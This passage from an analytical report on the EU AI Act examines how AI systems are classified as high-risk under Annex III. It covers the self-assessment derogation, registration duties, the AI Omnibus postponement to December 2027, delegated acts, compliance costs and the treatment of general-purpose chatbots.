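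In paragraph 88 of the draft, the European Commission chooses the first reading. Meeting one condition is enough, there is no separate assessment of risk, and the system may be exempt even if some risk remains. But the Commission also says there that the conditions must be interpreted narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It says they must be read in light of the principle that the system should not materially influence the decision.

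These statements can be reconciled if material influence helps to decide whether a task is "narrow" or "preparatory", and the provider does not have to examine the risk again once a task has passed. But some of the Commission's own examples do not fit this reading. It exempts a program that calculates a pupil's average grade for the year, which the teacher then uses for the final evaluation. Recital 53 defines material influence as an impact on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of a decision. An average grade surely has such an impact, and a wrongly weighted test could change the pupil's result. The Commission also exempts software that flags duplicate applications to a university, although a wrongly flagged application might never be considered.

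None of these programs exercises judgement. The average is either right or wrong, and a person could check it. The Commission therefore seems to test whether the software evaluates anything, rather than how much the decision depends on it. This test is probably easier for a provider to apply than a full risk assessment, but it does not measure risk, because a mechanical error can harm someone as much as a biased ranking can. It also does not explain why the Commission treats the translation of applicants' documents as preparatory, since translating a reference letter involves plenty of judgement.

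Under condition (c), a flagged discrepancy is useful because it may lead someone to change a decision, and the Commission accepts that this condition allows a more substantive role than the others. A strict ban on influencing outcomes would leave the condition with little practical use. The main safeguard is therefore human review, which depends largely on whether a busy reviewer goes back to the evidence.

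The Court of Justice could reject the Commission's reading and require a provider to meet the general standard as well. A provider that relies on one of the conditions would be wise to record why its system's output is unlikely to change a decision, even though the Commission does not ask for this.

### Self-assessment and its checks

The civil society organisations that opposed the exception in 2023 objected mainly that providers would judge their own systems. A company avoids most of the Act's costs if it finds its system exempt, so it has an obvious incentive to reach that conclusion. Common guidelines could make interpretations more uniform across countries, but authorities would still need enough staff to check companies' assessments.

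The Act requires the provider to document its assessment and give it to authorities on request. According to the European Commission, the assessment should describe the system's intended purpose and explain why its use is listed, which exemption condition the system meets and why, and why it does not profile anyone. The Commission also encourages organisations that buy an exempt system to look up its entry in the EU database.

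Article 80 allows market surveillance authorities to evaluate how a provider has classified its system. If they conclude that the system is high-risk, they can order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements and take corrective action. They can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to circumvent the rules. The mention of circumvention suggests that a provider that made an honest mistake would first have to correct it. Intent may be difficult to prove when the guidelines are unclear, but a company that ignored one of the Commission's explicit examples would have a harder time arguing that it acted in good faith.

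These powers reasonably answer the objection if authorities use them. However, they apply after the sale, when an exempt tool may already have processed thousands of applications. Registration matters because authorities also have to know that the system exists, and rejected applicants are unlikely to complain about software they have never heard of.

### The dispute over registration

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of simplifications to the AI Act (Pingen, 2026, *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*). One of them would have abolished the duty to register exempt systems. Providers would still have had to write their assessments, but neither the public nor the authorities would have had a list of the companies that had done so.

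Two data protection bodies objected to the change in a joint opinion of 20 January 2026: the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. In a statement the next day, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) warned that the change would significantly undermine accountability and encourage providers to claim exemptions they were not entitled to in order to avoid public scrutiny. According to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, they also expected it to make systems harder to trace and to deprive deployers of information they need for their own checks.

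In the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and the Council kept the duty to register exempt systems, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" in recital 22. They also wanted to make it simpler and more proportionate, so they deleted points 7 and 9 from Section B of Annex VIII, which sets out what the provider of an exempt system must enter in the database.

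Statewatch's *Annex II* reproduces the original wording. Point 7 required a short summary of the provider's grounds for considering its system not high-risk. Point 9 required a list of the member states where the system was on the market, in service or otherwise available. The current version, in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, still requires the provider's name and contact details, the system's trade name, its intended purpose, the condition or conditions the provider relies on, and whether the system is still on the market.

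Someone who looks up the admissions sorter will therefore see that its provider relies on condition (a), but not why. The stated purpose may give some indication, but if the entry reads "organises applications", a reader can't tell whether the software sorts them by level or by promise. Point 7 would have been the natural place to explain this. The deletion doesn't save providers much work, because they must still write the full assessment that the summary would have been based on.

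Deleting point 9 probably saves more, since providers had to keep the list of countries up to date. But a student organisation in Portugal can no longer use the database to find out which exempt admissions tools are available there, although providers of high-risk systems must still list the countries where they sell them. National authorities also lose this information from the database, but they can ask a provider for its full assessment. The Act does not give applicants or the public that right.

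## Applying and changing the list: postponement, amendment and self-classification

Providers of Annex III systems originally had to comply with the AI Act from 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus postponed this to 2 December 2027. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, and the new regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

### The case for delay

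In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council say they postponed the date mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise companies were not ready in time. They argue that keeping the old date would have risked significantly higher costs.

The standards matter because a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. Without them, a provider has to decide for itself, for example, what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is, and hope that the authorities agree. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies. According to the European Parliament's timeline of the Act, the two bodies missed deadlines of April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, when the rest were still in development. The second reason is more awkward, because the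 governments that voted for the delay in the Council were also responsible for setting up the authorities.

In an open letter of July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in applying the Act. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. In September, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, said that the high-risk rules should wait until their drawbacks were better understood, and in November the Commission proposed the delay. The companies got less than they wanted, because the high-risk rules were delayed by only 16 months and the rules for general-purpose models had already started to apply in August 2025. The campaign probably helped, but the missing standards were also a reason for delay, so it is hard to tell how much.

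More than 120 civil society organisations and trade unions opposed the Commission's wider package of digital reforms that November, describing it as a historic rollback of digital rights. For Annex III, the delay disadvantages people whom listed systems already assess. Proving that a recruitment tool is free of bias is harder without a standard, but it is still possible to check for bias.

The Commission had wanted the duties to apply after it had confirmed that standards or other support were available, or from December 2027 at the latest. Parliament and the Council chose a fixed date instead. Companies can plan for it more easily, but the duties will now apply even if the standards are unfinished.

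### Systems already on the market

Under the amended Article 111(2), a system that is on the market before 2 December 2027 does not have to meet the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly after that date. The European Parliament and Council explain that this exemption covers a whole type and model, so once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling identical ones without certification. A company that finishes a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 therefore has a good reason to sell the first unit before 2 December. The bans in Article 5 still apply to exempt systems.

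For many products this protection may not last long, because software changes constantly. Recital 177 of the Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. But an older system never had such an assessment, so there is nothing to compare the change with. It is also unclear what a "unit" is when all customers use the same online service.

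The Commission's draft guidelines still gave August 2026 as the cut-off for old systems. In its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), the Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents companies that sell software to other businesses, asked for a correction. The amended article instead ties the cut-off to the date on which the high-risk rules start to apply.

A bank can keep using an old credit-scoring system indefinitely as long as its design stays the same. But if a system is intended for a public authority, such as a benefits office, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. The AI Omnibus postponed the rules but not this deadline, so authorities with older systems have two years and eight months after the rules start to apply, instead of the original four years. AI components of the EU's large migration and security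 databases, such as the Visa Information System, have until the end of 2030 if they were in place before 2 August 2027.

### Who can change the list

The Commission can change much of Annex III through delegated acts, which do not need a new law. The conditions depend on the change.

| Change | Who decides | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Add or modify a use case within the eight areas | Commission, Article 7(1) | The risk is at least as great as that of systems already listed |
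| Remove a use case | Commission, Article 7(3) | The systems no longer pose significant risks, and overall protection does not fall |
| Add or modify a condition of the derogation | Commission, Article 6(6) | Concrete and reliable evidence of listed systems that pose no significant risk |
| Delete a condition of the derogation | Commission, Article 6(7) | Concrete and reliable evidence that protection requires it |
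| Add a new area or extend an area heading | Parliament and Council | New legislation |

The Commission must consider eleven criteria in Article 7(2) when it judges the risk of a use. They include how widely the system is used, what harm it has already caused, whether those affected can opt out, how much weaker their position is than the deployer's, and whether a bad outcome is easy to reverse. They also include the system's benefits and whether other EU law already offers protection. Under Article 6(8), changes to the derogation's conditions may not lower the overall level of protection.

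Article 7(1) applies the same test to modifying an entry as to adding one, which makes sense if the Commission wants to widen the entry but not if it wants to narrow it. The Commission's draft guidelines group amending an entry with removing one, under the stricter test of Article 7(3). That is probably the safer reading for a change that would take systems off the list.

Parliament and the Council each have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend the period by another three. An objection from either one stops the act, though Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object and the Council needs a qualified majority. The Commission has the power to adopt these acts until August 2029. The power then renews for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it at any time.

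Some of the uses that legislators dropped in 2023 could return by this route. For example, police crime analytics could be added to area 6 if the Commission could show that it poses as much risk as the uses already there. A companion chatbot for lonely teenagers does not obviously belong to any of the eight areas, so listing that use would probably require a new law.

### The reviews

Article 112 of the Act requires the European Commission to assess once a year whether Annex III needs amending. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must also report on whether to extend the area headings or add new ones.

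The first annual report, the European Commission's *Rapport adopté en application de l'article 112, paragraphe 1* (2026), reached the Council on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Omnibus shortly afterwards without changing the wording of Annex III. The Commission also used its consultation on the draft guidelines to collect suggestions for the annual review, but the consultation opened only the day before the report reached the Council, so the replies can only inform a later report.

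This process may be too slow. The original Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption, and the first report on possible new areas is not due until 2028. If the Commission then proposed a new area, the duties might not apply until well into the 2030s. The AI Omnibus took less than eight months, which suggests that legislators can move quickly, but they were working against a deadline and mostly relaxing rules.

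The opposite worry is that companies may invest in a product whose use is later added to the list. BSA welcomed the draft's statement that only delegated acts can modify the list, because this gives companies a predictable baseline. Civil society groups have more reason to worry about removals, since the Commission can remove a use case without Parliament voting for it. However, the conditions for removal are demanding, and a court could check whether the Commission had met them.

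So far the arguments have mostly been about the guidelines, which can change what the list covers without amending its text. BSA wants the Commission to treat software that checks whether applicants have the experience a recruiter asked for as a narrow procedural task. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* summarises opposing requests from CDT Europe, a digital rights organisation that wants to include feedback tools that influence how pupils learn and systems that administer tax credits. CDT Europe also opposes any exclusion of systems based on linear or logistic regression, two simple statistical methods. Such an exclusion could matter a great deal in credit scoring, where lenders have used logistic regression for decades.

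### How many systems, and at what cost

Nobody knows how many AI systems are high-risk. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission assumed a share of 5 to 15% of AI applications to estimate the law's costs, but it did not count real products.

The best-known attempt to count high-risk systems came from appliedAI, a Munich-based initiative that helps companies adopt AI. In 2023 it reviewed 106 AI systems used in business and classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk. It could not classify the remaining 40%, so the high-risk share of its sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Many of the unclear cases concerned employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and product safety.

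In an earlier survey by appliedAI and several start-up associations, about a third of 113 European AI start-ups expected their systems to be high-risk. Neither sample represents the whole market, so these numbers do not refute the Commission's estimate. The start-ups were also judging their own products while the law was still changing, and may have had a reason to stress the burden. The large share of unclear cases in the appliedAI study is more informative, because the people who judged them had studied the text.

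All of these figures predate the final version of Article 6(3) and the Commission's examples. The 2026 draft would settle some of the cases that were unclear in 2023, and paragraph 12, discussed below, could add a large new group. The EU database should eventually provide better numbers, although it will miss older systems that are exempt from the rules and companies that wrongly believe their product is not listed.

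The cost estimates are also old. In the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal, the Commission expected compliance to cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and verification to cost another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5 to 9% of the system's value. Users would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. A study for the Commission estimated that building a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000. A large manufacturer may already have paid for one, but a start-up probably has not.

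Mills attributes to the Commission a cost range of €23,850 to €40,400 per system, well above the estimate in the 2021 memorandum. Companies should not budget with this range unless they can find its source and see what it includes. An average per system is also of limited use because much of the cost is fixed, and a company with ten similar products can spread it across them.

### "Are we high-risk?"

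Many companies' first question about the Act is whether their AI tools are high-risk. The law firm DLA Piper writes in *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) that organisations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT are automatically high-risk. Legal and privacy departments often ask the same about "assistive" software for human resources.

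The high-risk label applies to an AI system with a particular purpose, not to a company. A bank may be the provider of its own credit-scoring model and the deployer of a CV-ranking tool it has bought, while its customer service chatbot is not high-risk. Its duties differ in each case. The bank first has to establish which of its programs count as AI, and DLA Piper reports that financial firms still find this difficult.

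Marketing texts count as evidence of a system's purpose, so the law firm Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high-risk AI finally published* suggests that providers of broadly applicable systems may want to revisit their sales materials and terms of use. Advertising a chatbot as good at shortlisting job candidates, for example, can override a legal disclaimer.

Such disclaimers also affect a provider's duties to other companies. Under Article 25(1), a company that changes an ordinary system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk becomes its provider. The original provider must then hand over documentation and help with compliance, unless it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. Customers who need that help have reason to check for this clause before they sign. Suppliers of components for high-risk systems must also agree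 in writing with the provider on what information and technical access they will give. In the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council made breaches of both duties subject to fines.

A contract can settle who pays for an audit or who supplies the logs, but it can't remove a deployer's duties under the Act. Even if a vendor promises that its recruitment software is "AI Act compliant", the employer has to inform workers and assign someone to oversee the software.

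### General-purpose systems and paragraph 12

A general-purpose chatbot can rank CVs, grade essays and summarise asylum interviews. Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, high-risk uses count as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and does not consistently limit its application or exclude those uses. The system is then high-risk. This applies in particular where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

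An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or overall presentation promote the excluded use. Limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all materials. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) concludes that broad disclaimers and generic contractual exclusions will not work. A rule against automated hiring decisions "without human review" would presumably not exempt a ranking tool either, because such a tool is high-risk even when a recruiter reviews its output.

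DLA Piper reads the paragraph as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, which providers may find hard to rebut. Many providers advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public administration. According to Borak's *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (2026), business groups fear that the guidelines will classify too many systems as high-risk, including general-purpose ones. DIHK, the umbrella organisation of the German chambers of commerce, asked for more legal certainty about intended purpose.

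The most detailed objection is in BSA's *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026). BSA argues that no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use of a general-purpose system, so the Commission is now classifying systems by their capability instead of their purpose. BSA wants the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses. It argues that Article 25 already makes a customer the provider if that customer puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use.

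BSA exaggerates what the Commission demands. Paragraph 12 concerns how a provider describes and limits its product, and does not require the provider to make every other use impossible. But BSA's criticism of the wording is reasonable. Two paragraphs earlier, the Commission distinguishes intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, so foreseeability is an odd way to establish what a provider intends. Article 25 also refers to general-purpose systems that have "not been classified as high-risk", so legislators evidently expected some of them to stay outside the category.

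The dispute is largely about who must carry out the provider's duties. A small employer might, for example, use a general chatbot to rank applicants. If the chatbot's intended purpose includes recruitment, its maker is the provider and the employer has only the lighter duties of a deployer. If the maker has properly excluded recruitment, the employer may become the provider and have to write technical documentation for a model whose inner workings it has never seen. BSA's solution is simple for software companies, but it would often leave the duties with the party least able to fulfil them. The maker, though, may not know how its customers are using the chatbot.

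CDT Europe also wants the Commission to specify when a deployer takes over a provider's responsibilities, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on this. In the meantime, providers will probably respond to paragraph 12 by writing longer and more specific exclusions. Some may instead sell a separate version for recruitment or education and certify only that one.

The Commission's AI Office, rather than national authorities, will decide some of these cases. The AI Omnibus gives it exclusive responsibility, with some exceptions, for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. The AI Office would therefore normally judge whether a chatbot is high-risk if the chatbot's maker also trained the model. The national authority still decides if a start-up builds a recruitment assistant on another company's model.

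### High risk and systemic risk

"Systemic risk", which people often confuse with "high-risk", is a term the Act uses for the most capable general-purpose models. It depends on a model's capabilities and reach, not on its use. The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

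A small program that scores loan applicants is high-risk but poses no systemic risk in this sense. A frontier model may pose systemic risk without being a high-risk system, since it has no use of its own until somebody builds a product on it. If a company uses such a model in a tool for grading final exams, the systemic-risk rules apply to the model and the high-risk rules apply to the tool. The Commission also has separate templates for reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems and with models that pose systemic risk, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.
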